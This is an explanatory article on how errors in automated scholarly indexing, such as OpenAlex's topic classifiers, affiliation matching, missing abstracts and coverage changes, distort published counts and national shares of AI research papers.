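# How errors in automated scholarly indexing distort maps of AI research trends

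## From a published paper to a figure about AI research

Bibliometrics is the study of research through data about its publications, such as how many papers appear on a subject, who wrote them, where the authors work and which later papers cite them. Governments, universities and journalists use it to find out whether China publishes more on artificial intelligence than the United States, how fast the field is growing, and who pays for it. For example, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), put the number of English-language AI publications in computer science at about 258,000 for 2024, and China's share at 17.8%.

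The analysts took those 258,000 papers from a large database in which software, not human readers, had already given each paper a subject, a set of authors, their institutions and a country. Any of these assignments can be wrong. Many of the mistakes don't affect the final figure, but some create a lead or a trend that does not exist, so it matters where in the process they arise.

### OpenAlex and the databases before it

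Citation databases began in 1963 with Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, which covered 613 journals and grew into Web of Science. Web of Science had almost no competition until 2004, when the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus, which covered more journals in the social sciences and humanities and more work in languages other than English. *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025) traces this history. Web of Science and Scopus both require a subscription.

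Microsoft offered a free alternative, Microsoft Academic Graph, which linked papers to authors, institutions and subjects. In May 2021 it announced that it would shut the service down. A small nonprofit, OurResearch, launched OpenAlex as a drop-in replacement on 1 January 2022. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, explain that the new database took over much of Microsoft's data on older works and trained its first subject classifier on Microsoft's corpus. Some of OpenAlex's older records therefore reflect decisions that Microsoft's software made.

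The paid databases Scopus and Web of Science select journals and then index what those journals publish. OpenAlex instead collects individual works (its term for any indexed item, such as an article, preprint, conference paper or book) from wherever it can find them. It then tries to connect each one to a journal, as its blog post *A major cleanup of journal records in OpenAlex* (2026) explains. This approach makes OpenAlex much bigger than the paid databases, but also messier, because no editor vets the sources first. Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, counted 243 million records in the August 2023 release of OpenAlex, against 71 million in their copy of Web of Science and 66 million in Scopus.

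Analysts accepted the messy data for fairly practical reasons. OpenAlex is free to download, and its licence lets anyone republish the data. Culbert and colleagues point out that the terms of the paid databases forbid sharing their data, so nobody without a subscription can rerun a study that uses them. With OpenAlex, a researcher can keep a snapshot, a dated copy of the whole database, and give it to a critic. Its wider coverage is especially appealing for AI, because so much of the field's work appears in conferences and preprint repositories. Of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, about 62,500 were in repositories such as arXiv.

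The AI Index moved to OpenAlex in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* notes that earlier editions relied on outside providers with different data and classification methods. The OECD's AI observatory also draws its publication charts from OpenAlex, under rules set out in its *OpenAlex Methodological note*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead maintains its own Merged Academic Corpus, which combines several sources. The corpus now runs through an in-house program for identifying organizations and countries, according to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* from CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

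### One paper through the chain

Suppose three researchers write a paper on using a neural network to detect rice disease in drone photographs. Two work at American universities, and the third, Y. Zhang, works at a university in Wuhan. They post a preprint on arXiv in November 2024, and a journal publishes the final version the following May under a slightly different title.

The journal's publisher registers the article with Crossref, a nonprofit that issues DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly documents. The publisher also submits metadata, including the title, authors, affiliations, date, references, and sometimes an abstract. Crossref passes this on without cleaning or correcting it, so a field the publisher leaves empty stays empty for everyone who uses the data. Such gaps can result from company practice. Borrego and Urbano cite a study by van Eck and Waltman which found that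 some large publishers, including Elsevier and IEEE, which publishes a great deal of computer science, deposited no abstracts at all in 2023 and 2024. No program has made a mistake yet, but a later one may have only a title to work from.

OpenAlex collects the Crossref and arXiv records separately. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, software compares each incoming record with the works already in the database, by DOI or other metadata, and either adds the information to an existing work or creates a new one. The rice paper should become one work with two versions. If the changed title prevents a match, OpenAlex holds two works, and a yearly tally counts the paper in both 2024 and 2025. The opposite mistake merges two different papers, so the count omits one of them. Borrego and Urbano show a duplicate that remained, a *Nature* article with one record under the journal, with 3,729 citations,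 and another under the medical index PubMed, with 66,550.

Software also classifies each document by type and language. A report that counts only articles will miss a paper tagged as a dataset, and the AI Index counts only publications in English. In July 2026, Mantena, an engineer at OpenAlex, announced a new classifier that changed the document types of millions of works.

OpenAlex then classifies the paper by subject. It currently sorts works into about 4,500 research areas called topics. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, a language model assigns each work up to three of them based on its title, abstract and source name. The most likely one becomes the primary topic, which also determines the work's broader field. The rice paper could reasonably go under computer vision or plant disease. If plant disease becomes its primary topic, a count of computer science papers by primary topic will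 miss it.

The organization that publishes the figure usually makes a second decision about which papers count as AI research. For its 2025 edition, the AI Index ran a separate AI classifier, but only on papers that already carried OpenAlex's computer science label. Stanford HAI acknowledged that this may have left out AI research in other fields. A rice paper without that label, for example, would never reach the AI classifier. The OECD uses an older set of OpenAlex tags called concepts, and CSET applies its own machine-learning classifiers. The same paper can therefore be counted as AI research in one report and agriculture in another, even if nobody has made a mistake.

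### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how accurately a label is applied. Precision is the share of items given the label that fit it, and recall is the share of items fitting the label that receive it.

Suppose an index holds 1,000 papers, 100 of which are about AI. Software labels 120 papers as AI, and 90 of those labels are correct. Precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The software misses 10 AI papers and wrongly includes 30 others, so the published count is 120, which is 20% too high.

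The two measures together determine the error in a count:

$$\text{labelled papers} = \text{true papers} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Here the software labels 100 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 120 papers. A poor classifier can therefore give the correct total. With precision and recall both at 75%, the software labels exactly 100 papers, because the 25 it labels wrongly offset the 25 it misses. Those errors can still distort a breakdown by country, which depends on which papers were labeled.

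A measured growth rate is correct only if the ratio of recall to precision stays the same from year to year, so that every annual count is off by the same factor. Suppose the true number of AI papers stays at 100 for two years and precision stays at 75%, but better abstracts raise recall from 75% to 90% in the second year. The count rises from 100 to 120, and a chart would show 20% growth in a field that had not grown. Bibliometricians call a jump caused by a change in data or method a series break.

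Designers of a classifier can usually raise its recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse. A broad rule finds nearly all the AI papers but also includes many that merely mention a neural network. A strict rule excludes most of those but misses more of the AI papers. The better choice depends on the use. A broad rule can work for a reading list because the compiler can remove irrelevant papers by hand, which isn't possible for someone publishing a national total.

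### From names to countries

OpenAlex next has to identify the authors. "Y. Zhang" could be any of a huge number of people. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals that its program weighs when assigning papers to author profiles: similarity of names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns, and ORCID, a personal identifier that researchers can register for themselves. The program can by mistake split one person's papers across several profiles or merge several people's papers into one profile.

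Confusing one author with another can also distort a count of papers by country, although confusing two Zhangs in Wuhan does not change China's total. When a paper lacks an affiliation, the country data that the AI Index takes from OpenAlex may be inferred from the author's most recent publications, as Stanford HAI states in both editions. If the rice paper arrives without affiliations, and the software has merged its Y. Zhang with a namesake in Singapore, then Singapore can gain a paper. Mistakes about institutions can also cause mistakes about authors, because institutions are one of the six signals used to tell authors apart.

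If the affiliation is present, it is free text, as the author or publisher typed it. OpenAlex has found almost 200,000 different strings for the University of British Columbia alone, including departments, translations, misspellings and stray formatting codes. A matching program compares each string with the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research institutions. The current version, described in OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*, finds about 18 candidate institutions, scores each one, and selects none, one or several. The country normally comes from the registry's entry for the matched institution. If no institution fits but the address includes a country, OpenAlex uses that.

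A wrong match can credit a paper to the wrong country. OpenAlex's blog reports that the software linked a Japanese firm, the System Equipments division of Asahi Engineering, to a Chinese organization registered under a very similar name. Small companies and institutes without a ROR entry are most at risk of this error, because the software has no correct entry to choose. When the software finds no match and no address supplies a country either, the paper still counts towards the world total, but it is listed under "unknown" and not credited to any country.

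### One unit in a national total

If everything has gone well, the rice paper now has two American authors and one Chinese author. How much does each country get?

Under full counting, each country on a paper gets one full credit, however many of its authors are listed. A paper with two American authors and one Chinese author therefore adds one paper to each country's total. The AI Index counts this way. Under fractional counting, the countries share a single credit. The OECD offers this alongside the raw count and, according to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, divides the credit equally among authors, so the United States would get two-thirds of the same paper and China one-third.

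Full and fractional counting measure different things, and neither is the correct method. Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in, which favours countries whose researchers often write with foreigners. Fractional counting is closer to a country's portion of the world's output. The choice of denominator also affects a country's share. In the AI Index, the national and regional shares, including "unknown", add up to 100%. If each were a percentage of papers, the total would normally exceed 100%, because a paper written jointly by researchers in two countries appears under both. The denominator therefore seems to be the number of country credits. On that basis, "China's share" is somewhat smaller than the percentage of papers with a Chinese author.

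The effect of an indexing error also depends on the counting method. If the software fails to read one American affiliation on the rice paper, the full count doesn't change, because the other American author still earns the United States credit for the paper. Under fractional counting, the United States loses a third of a paper, or, if the analyst drops authors without a country and divides again, the United States and China get half each. If the software misses the Chinese affiliation instead, China's full count falls by a whole paper. Under full counting, a country that tends to supply a single co-author on other people's papers is therefore more vulnerable to missed affiliations than one that supplies whole teams.

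### Random and systematic error

Random errors are equally likely to affect any paper, while systematic errors affect some kinds of papers more than others. Random errors make groups on a map look more alike than they are. If country A has 800 papers and country B has 200, and the software swaps the country on one paper in ten at random, A ends up with 740 and B with 260. The map still shows A ahead, but by less than three to one instead of four to one.

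Systematic indexing errors can change which country leads when the counts are close. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports roughly 23,000 English-language articles on autonomous systems between 2019 and 2024. Authors in China appear on 19% of them and authors in the United States on 18%, or about 4,370 and 4,140 articles. If a database lost the affiliations on a random tenth of each country's articles, the counts would drop to around 3,930 and 3,730. Chance would shift the gap by a few dozen articles at most, so China would still lead narrowly. If the database lost the affiliations on a tenth of China's articles only, the United States would lead by about 200.

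Losses in real databases tend to be uneven because they follow publishers, languages and document types. Affiliation data in OpenAlex became scarcer around the November 2025 release of Walden, its rebuilt version. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* traced part of the decline to publishers that do not share affiliations through Crossref, including Elsevier and Springer Nature. Such a gap leads to the largest undercounts for the countries that publish most in those companies' journals.

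## Deciding which papers are about AI

Before anyone can count AI papers by country, software has to pick them out of hundreds of millions of works. Any paper the software misses is left out of every later figure. No standard method exists, and the methods in use agree less than published charts suggest. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) ran four of them on the same 72 million publications. Together, the methods identified about five million papers as AI, but all four agreed on only 595,000.

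### Concepts, OpenAlex's first subject tags

OpenAlex's first classification, inherited from Microsoft Academic Graph, had about 65,000 subject tags, called concepts, on six levels. Computer science was on the top level, with artificial intelligence and machine learning one level below. OpenAlex trained a neural network to keep tagging new papers the way Microsoft had. The network used each paper's title, abstract, journal name and document type to calculate a probability for every concept. According to OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)*, software also added the broader concepts above each assigned concept, so a paper that only used a machine-learning technique could get a broad tag such as computer science.

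OpenAlex's *End-to-End Process for Concept Tagging* reports a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.68 for the network overall, and 0.47 and 0.71 for the level that includes artificial intelligence. These low scores measure agreement with Microsoft's tags, not with the judgement of human readers, so they are little evidence of how often either OpenAlex or Microsoft identified AI papers correctly. For example, OpenAlex counted the tag "computer science" as an error on a paper about magnetic levitation control because Microsoft had left it out.

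The OECD uses OpenAlex's concept tags to identify AI papers. It counts works tagged artificial intelligence or machine learning, and counts works on computer vision or natural language processing only if they also have one of those two tags. OpenAlex has since frozen the concepts and no longer assigns them to new works, so a count that relies on them will eventually stop finding new papers, even if the field keeps growing.

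### Topics, and the switch of October 2026

OpenAlex replaced its concepts with topics in 2024. To create the topics, OpenAlex and researchers at Leiden University grouped works that cite one another into about 4,500 clusters. A language model wrote a name and description for each cluster, and OpenAlex then assigned each cluster to a subfield from Scopus's subject categories. *An open approach for classifying research publications*, a post on the Leiden researchers' blog, Leiden Madtrics, calls the names a substantial improvement on earlier ones but adds that the team did not evaluate them systematically.

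A separate program assigns topics to individual works. Until October 2026, this was a neural network that predicted a work's citation cluster from whichever of its title, abstract, journal and references OpenAlex had. OpenAlex replaced it with a language model, Qwen3-8B, which it fine-tuned on two million works labelled with topics by another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new classifier does not use references and assigns the topic that best fits the text. A paper on rice disease that mostly cites work on image recognition could therefore easily change topic.

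OpenAlex tested both classifiers on random works for which two AI judges had chosen a topic from the title and abstract. The new classifier matched the judges' choice 81.7% of the time and the old one 24.8%. OpenAlex acknowledges that this overstates the improvement, because the judges worked from the same text as the new classifier, while the old one had a different aim. The comparison on arXiv papers is fairer because arXiv authors choose their own subject categories. The new classifier put 83% of those papers in the matching field, compared with 75% for the old one.

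The 24.8% also counts only exact matches among 4,516 topics. At the level of OpenAlex's 26 fields, the old classifier matched the AI judges 44.0% of the time and the new one 89.6%. OpenAlex found the largest gains on datasets, works with no abstract, and works not in English, all of which are uncommon on arXiv.

The new classifier also gives each topic a probability. OpenAlex reports that the chosen topic has a probability of at least 90% for 64% of works, and that the classifier is right on 94.5% of those. If both figures come from the same test as the 81.7%, it is right on only about 59% of the rest. Papers that apply AI to another subject are probably overrepresented among these less certain works, because two topics fit them about equally well.

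Analysts usually count papers by primary topic alone, which misses a paper's other subjects. Borrego and Urbano cite an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification did not include law. Searching all three of a work's topics finds more of the AI papers, but also more that only touch on AI.

The switch changed which works belong to a topic but not the topic's name, so charts made before and after it can have the same label but describe different papers. OpenAlex did not alter the modification dates when it reassigned the topics, so a local copy of the database updated by downloading only changed records will mix old topic assignments for older works with new assignments for newer ones. OpenAlex has kept the old assignments as they stood on 5 October 2026 for analysts who need to reproduce an earlier report.

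### The 77 topics under artificial intelligence

Using OpenAlex's Artificial Intelligence subfield, one of 252, as a list of AI papers would include topics that are hard to defend as AI. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) lists the subfield's 77 topics. Many obviously belong, such as "Natural Language Processing Techniques" and "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)". The more doubtful ones include "Internet Traffic Analysis and Secure E-voting", "Linguistic Studies and Language Acquisition", "Seismology and Earthquake Studies" and "Organizational and Employee Performance". At least six topics concern cryptography, computer security or quantum computing.

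Some of these names may make the papers seem less relevant to AI than they are. A language model wrote each name to describe a whole cluster, and a cluster called "Solar Radiation and Photovoltaics" could consist largely of papers that forecast solar output with neural networks. That explanation doesn't work well for cryptography.

The omissions probably matter more. None of the 77 topics is about computer vision as such, because OpenAlex follows Scopus in giving it a separate subfield, Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) assembled about 247,000 AI papers that appeared on arXiv between 2010 and 2022, and a third of them carried the computer vision label. Some of those would also fit a machine-learning topic, so the AI subfield may not lose the full third. But counting AI papers by the AI subfield alone leaves out much of the work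 on recognizing images.

Tan and colleagues counted a paper in another science as drawing on AI if it cited at least one work in the subfield. Under this rule, a biology paper whose only computing reference is to an image-recognition network might not count as using AI, while one that cites a study of e-voting would. They acknowledge that the subfield can miss AI papers and include loosely related ones.

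### The AI Index's two filters

The AI Index identifies AI papers with the CSO Classifier rather than OpenAlex's AI subfield. The classifier is built around the Computer Science Ontology, a large, automatically generated taxonomy of research areas in computing. It first searches a paper's title and abstract for phrases that match the name of a research area almost exactly. It then uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together) to find areas that the paper discusses under other names. Finally, it adds the broader areas above each match, so a paper on a specific kind of neural network also receives more general labels.

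Because this program sees only papers already labelled computer science, an AI paper has to pass both filters, and their losses multiply:

$$\text{total recall} = \text{share of AI papers labelled computer science} \times \text{share of those that the AI classifier finds}$$

If OpenAlex labels 80% of AI papers as computer science and the classifier finds 90% of those, total recall is 72%. Although neither filter looks bad alone, together they miss 28% of AI papers.

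The classifier runs only on papers that look like computer science. Those are probably the easiest AI papers to recognize, so its recall should be higher on them than on AI papers in general. Multiplying any two published recall figures is therefore the wrong way to calculate overall recall.

A change in the first filter can also make AI research appear to grow when it has not, even if the second filter stays the same. Suppose OpenAlex's results on arXiv papers held for AI papers too, so that its new classifier gives 83% of them the computer science label and the old one gave 75%. If the AI classifier still finds 90% of the papers it receives, total recall rises from 67.5% to 74.7%, and the AI count rises by 11% although the actual number of AI papers has not changed. This is only a rough guide, because the 75% and 83% cover papers from all of arXiv's fields.

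### Keyword lists and labels from arXiv

Keyword lists are the simplest method. An analyst writes down terms such as "deep learning" and counts every paper with one of them in its title or abstract. CSET built its list in 2019 and 2020. Its analysts started with a few obvious terms, looked for other phrases in the same papers, and kept those that appeared mostly in relevant work. The final list had 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. Some of these terms are also used outside AI. "Active learning" is also a classroom method, and psychologists study "spatial learning" in rats. The list is also out of date. It includes the restricted Boltzmann machine, which was popular around 2010, but has no entry for large language models.

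CSET prefers to define AI by how researchers label their own papers. Researchers who post a paper on arXiv tag it with subject categories, and volunteer moderators review the tags. CSET counts a paper as AI if it is tagged as artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, or robotics. It fine-tunes SPECTER, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers, to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper would have one of these tags. CSET can apply this classifier to English-language papers from any source, and retrain it as researchers change what they call AI. ETO's *Documentation* describes an add-on that supplies these labels for works in OpenAlex.

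Schoeberl and colleagues compared both methods with two others. The first uses Microsoft's fields of study, the taxonomy behind OpenAlex's concepts. CSET's version of this method scores how closely a paper's text resembles the Wikipedia text about each field. The second, the Map of Science, groups papers by citation and counts every paper in a cluster as AI if most of them appear to be about AI. They tested all four methods against arXiv's tags and then against about 88,000 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The fourth column below is derived from the two before it, as the next part explains.

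| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Papers counted per 100 true AI papers | Recall on top conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 79% | 62% | 78 | 50% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 80 | 44% |
| Map of Science | 89% | 72% | 81 | 76% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 89% | 87% | 98 | 81% |

The arXiv-trained classifier clearly performs better, although both tests favour it. In the first, CSET used test papers held back from training, but the same community had tagged both sets. In the second, many of the conference papers were in the training data. However, the 81% understates how well the classifier finds AI research, because these conferences also publish work on other subjects. One paper it "missed" was a study of an anonymous online marketplace, which most readers would not call AI.

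*An ensemble approach for research article classification* combines several of these techniques. It applies a decision tree, a language model and pattern matching to different parts of each record, then uses another program to merge the results. On a hand-labelled set of papers from Web of Science, it reached a recall of about 97% and a precision of 92%. These are the best figures of any method here, but Web of Science selects its journals, and the method could easily do worse on OpenAlex's messier records.

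### How wrong labels can give the right total

The number of papers correctly labelled as AI equals the true count of AI papers times recall. It also equals the observed count (all papers labelled as AI) times precision. Setting the two equal gives the formula in the previous section, in which the observed count is the true count times recall divided by precision.

CSET's first classifier, from 2019, had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85 on arXiv papers. About one in six of the papers it labelled as AI were not about AI, but it missed a similar number of AI papers, so its total was only 2% too high (0.85 / 0.83 ≈ 1.02). The 2023 version, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but its total is 2% too low, so it is no better for counting AI papers. If an analyst switched from the old classifier to the new one partway through a time series,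 the switch alone would lower the count by about 4.5%.

Classification errors can distort countries' shares of AI papers even when they barely change the total. Suppose 38 of 100 true AI papers are Chinese. By the 2019 figures, the software finds 85 of the 100 and adds about 17 papers that aren't AI. Suppose also that 38% of the 85 are Chinese but 60% of the false ones are, perhaps because Chinese universities publish a lot of image processing that resembles AI. China's measured share is then almost 42% instead of 38%, although the total is off by only 2%.

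### Language models as annotators

A general-purpose language model can label papers from a description of the task in a prompt, without a large training set. Toney-Wails and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. The best prompts matched arXiv's tags on 94% of a sample of papers, but a program that never used the AI label would have scored about 84%, because only about 16% of the arXiv papers in their data were about AI. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to wording. Its agreement with the tags rose from 78% to 92% when the prompt told it to label a paper as AI only if confident.

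They then used GPT's labels on about 76,000 works from OpenAlex to train a conventional classifier. It recognized 82% of papers from top AI conferences, compared with 73% for one trained on arXiv's tags and 48% for one trained on OpenAlex's concepts. But on a test set labeled by GPT, its precision was only 0.70 and its recall was 0.92. Dividing recall by precision shows that its total would be 31% too high. Anyone who looked only at the conference results would wrongly choose this classifier for counting papers.

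CSET later used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to identify papers on narrower subjects. The model summarized each paper in a sentence, then classified the summary in response to a second prompt. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0 for papers on developing large language models, and 0.86 and 0.73 for papers on chip design and fabrication. The procedure therefore overcounts the language model papers by about 14% and undercounts the chip papers by about 15%, which would distort any comparison of the two.

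*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a project from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, searches for papers in any field that use AI as a research method. The researchers gave the abstracts of about 228 million works from OpenAlex to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. From each abstract, the model first copied out the sentences that describe the study's methods, then listed those methods and classified each as AI or not. These two steps help exclude papers that only mention AI in passing.

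To check the results, five people coded 911 abstracts, with three reading each one. Against the labels the coders agreed on, the model had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2%, which implies that its total was about 16% too high. The figures rose to 85.8% and 97.9% after a further round reconciled the coders' labels with the model's. The first pair is more informative because the model's output influenced the revised labels.

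Castro-Torres and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have overestimated the use of AI, because they found 6.7% false negatives and only 0.88% false positives. They seem to have swapped the two figures. Their precision is lower than their recall, so false positives must outnumber false negatives, and the ratio between the two percentages matches their precision and recall only if the labels are exchanged.

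### Why rare subjects are hard to count

Precision is not a fixed property of a classifier. It also depends on how common AI papers are in the collection. If AI papers make up a share $p$ of the collection, the classifier finds a fraction $r$ of them, and it wrongly labels a fraction $f$ of all other papers, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 papers in a collection of 10,000 are about AI, it correctly labels 90 of them as AI and wrongly labels 99 of the other 9,900 as AI, so its precision is 48%. When AI papers reach 10% of the collection, the classifier correctly labels 900 papers as AI and wrongly labels 90, so its precision rises to 91%.

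With the same classifier in both cases, the measured share of AI papers rises from 1.89% to 9.9%. A tenfold rise looks roughly fivefold because false positives inflate the early figure far more than the later one. False positives also distort comparisons between fields. According to Castro-Torres and colleagues, fewer than 1% of papers in the arts and humanities use AI. At that level, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that most of the papers labelled as AI are mislabelled.

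Only 276 of the 11,456 papers in the GPT-trained classifier's test set, about 2.4%, were about AI. The classifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled just under 1% of the other papers as AI, but there were so many of those papers that the mistakes lowered its precision to 70%.

The 89% precision CSET published for its arXiv classifier does not necessarily hold for the whole scientific literature. AI made up 16% of the papers in CSET's test, but Toney-Wails and colleagues cite an estimate that it is about 3.8% of all scientific literature. The published precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 2%. With the same error rates across the whole literature, precision would fall to 63% and the count of AI papers would be 38% too high. Actual precision would probably be a good deal better, because the non-AI papers on arXiv are mostly physics, mathematics and other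 computer science, which are harder to tell from AI than a paper on nursing or medieval history.

Sampling can inflate measured recall in a similar way. Castro-Torres and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of abstracts that the model had labelled as using AI methods, other methods or no methods. This is a sensible way to get enough AI papers to check, but it gives too little weight to the much larger group of papers labelled non-AI, which contains the AI papers the model missed. Suppose 86% of papers labelled AI are labelled correctly, and 1% of all other papers are really AI. If a third of the sample is labelled AI, recall comes out at about 98%. If only 5% of papers are labelled AI, as might be true of the literature at large, the same error rates give a recall of about 82%. Unless the published recall was reweighted to correct for this, it is likely too high.

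### Missing and faulty abstracts

Nearly all of these methods depend on the abstract. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked what OpenAlex stores as the abstract. They sampled 10,000 English-language journal articles that had an abstract and at least one citation in the November 2025 snapshot. Two people and two AI systems rated the first 1,000. After the two people settled their disagreements, Claude Opus 4.6 applied the resulting rules to the full sample. It had matched the human verdict on 96% of the first 1,000.

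About 12% of the abstracts were faulty. The most common fault was too little content, often because a record from PubMed contained only the concluding sentences. Other records contained a citation, the opening of the introduction, a website's navigation menu, or text that broke off at exactly 200 characters. In one case the "abstract" was a log entry giving the name and size of an uploaded file. A classifier can almost never recognize AI research from an entry like that unless the title makes the topic clear.

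Older papers have more of these faults. Claude rejected 20.5% of abstracts from before 2000, around 11% or 12% from the 2000s and 2010s, and 6.5% from 2020 to 2025. If a classifier missed every AI paper with a faulty abstract, it would exaggerate growth from the pre-2000 period to the 2020s by 18%. The effect between the 2010s and the 2020s would be about 5%, and smaller in practice because classifiers can also use titles. So faulty abstracts don't explain the recent growth in AI papers, at least in journals. Kim and colleagues expect more faults in preprints and in papers that are uncited or not in English, which their sample excluded.

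Missing abstracts can do more damage to recent figures. OpenAlex's old concept tagger had a recall of 0.70 on papers with an abstract and 0.62 on papers without one. The gaps also depend on the publisher. IEEE, which publishes a lot of AI research, withheld abstracts from Crossref in 2023 and 2024. OpenAlex can collect abstracts from publishers' web pages instead, but according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), a fault in its own processing kept about three million of these, from 2024 to 2026, from reaching users. After fixing the fault, OpenAlex reran its topic classifier on 1.27 million works.

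Some works have no topic label at all. In February 2026, an OpenAlex user reported that 27% of works in the database had no topic, including more than 32 million articles (Augustyn, 2026, *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*). Another user replied that the gap began in October 2025, peaked in November, when probably more than 80% of works lacked a topic, and had closed by January. OpenAlex added topics to 35 million works on 3 March. Anyone who counted AI papers by topic just before that would have seen an apparent collapse in the field at the end of 2025. Calculating AI papers as a share of all papers with a topic would have given a more sensible result, as long as the gap affected all subjects about equally. Around 10% of works still have no topic, mostly because their records contain too little text to classify.

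Even an accurate abstract may not mention every method a paper uses. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran their method on the full text of about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE* and found AI methods in 7.6% of them. They found AI methods in only 2.1% of the same articles when they used the abstracts. They did not measure false positives in the full texts, so the true figure may lie between the two.

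The trend differs somewhat between full texts and abstracts, although they conclude that it is the same. In the full texts, the share of articles using AI rose about 2.2-fold, from 5.6% in the years up to 2019 to 12.4% in 2020–2024. In the abstracts, it rose about 4.2-fold, from 1.1% to 4.6%. Authors seem to have become more likely to mention AI in the abstract when they use it, and a study based on abstracts alone counts that change as growth in AI.

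### Error and disagreement about what AI is

Some differences between methods reflect disagreement about what counts as AI rather than mistakes. Two of the Barcelona coders, given the same abstract and instructions, agreed only about 75% of the time on whether its methods were AI. Some abstracts had a clear answer but were easy to misclassify, such as those where "AI" stood for autoinducer, a signalling molecule in bacteria. Others have no obvious answer. Artificial Bee Colony is an optimization technique that adapts as it runs but does not learn from data, and elastic net regularization is a statistical method that machine-learning researchers also use. A figure such as 95% accuracy is not meaningful for such papers, because there are no agreed answers to check a classifier against.

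Whether a paper should count as an AI paper also depends on the purpose of the count. Castro-Torres and colleagues separate papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. A legal article on liability for self-driving cars belongs in a survey of academic interest in AI, but not in a measure of how many scientists use it. A keyword search finds the article either way, so it is a false positive in the second case but not the first.

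The conference results reflect both disagreement about what counts as AI and classifier error. The arXiv-trained classifier in the 2024 study identified 86% of papers from a leading computer vision conference as AI, but only 21% from SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, which covers search engines and recommendation systems. Information retrieval has its own arXiv category, which CSET did not include among the six it counted as AI. Most of the 79% loss therefore results from a decision about what counts as AI. The same classifier also missed 32% of papers from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where that decision is a much less plausible explanation.

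An analyst can reduce error with better data or a better model, but has to settle a disagreement over what counts as AI by choosing a definition and stating it. When several definitions are reasonable, the analyst can check whether the conclusion holds under each. Schoeberl and colleagues' comparison of four methods allows this check for national shares. Authors in China appear on 35% of the AI papers found by the Map of Science, 38% of those found by the arXiv classifier, 41% with fields of study and 44% with keywords. Language explains part of the spread, since CSET's keyword list includes Chinese terms and its arXiv classifier works only on English text. The American share is 13% or 14% under every method. China is ahead under all four, but its share ranges from about 2.7 to 3.4 times the American share.

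## Which papers the index holds, and which it misses

A classifier can only label papers that are in OpenAlex, and OpenAlex includes a paper only if one of its sources has a record of it. Those sources include Crossref, older works from Microsoft Academic Graph, thousands of repositories, and DataCite, a separate registry that issues DOIs for arXiv preprints and many datasets. A recent paper can be missing if it has no DOI and its authors never posted it in a repository.

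Coverage changes whenever one of these sources opens, closes or changes how it delivers data. Before the Walden rebuild of November 2025, OpenAlex mostly used repository records to add detail to works it already had from publishers. Priem (2026) explains in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* that OpenAlex now creates works directly from repository records. OpenAlex (2026) reported that repositories and DataCite added 192 million works, bringing the total to 477 million. Most of these additions have poorer metadata and are labelled "expansion pack", and users can exclude them.

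*Walden* (2026) compares snapshots from September 2025 and February 2026, with the expansion pack included. For the publication years 2018 to 2024, the number of works with a DOI rose from about 60 million to 107 million. Works in repositories increased more than sixfold, and 6.4 million of the new records came from a catalogue of physical samples such as rocks. Journal articles and reviews increased by only 1%. Their increase was 3.2% for 2024 and close to zero for 2018 to 2021, partly because records for recent years arrive late. The choice of snapshot therefore affects counts of all works much more than counts of journal articles.

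### China's rise and fall in OpenAlex

China is the best-documented case of a source distorting a national trend. In OpenAlex, China's output climbs to the American level by 2011, falls steeply until 2016 and then rises again. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024) noticed the fluctuation in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, and Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) identified the cause in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*.

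From the June 2024 snapshot of OpenAlex, Zheng and colleagues selected articles, preprints and conference papers from 2000 to 2023 that were labelled as English and had an author in one of ten leading countries. This left about 43 million publications. China's output in this set rose and then fell, which did not happen for any of the other nine countries. In Web of Science and Scopus, China's output grew steadily throughout. The swing came from journal articles, not from preprints or conference papers.

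Zheng and colleagues checked one possible explanation, that OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China and later corrected the mistake. If so, some institutions should have disappeared from China's total between 2011 and 2016. The researchers found 301 institutions with papers in 2011 and none in 2016, looked up the 50 that had published the most, and confirmed that all 50 were in China.

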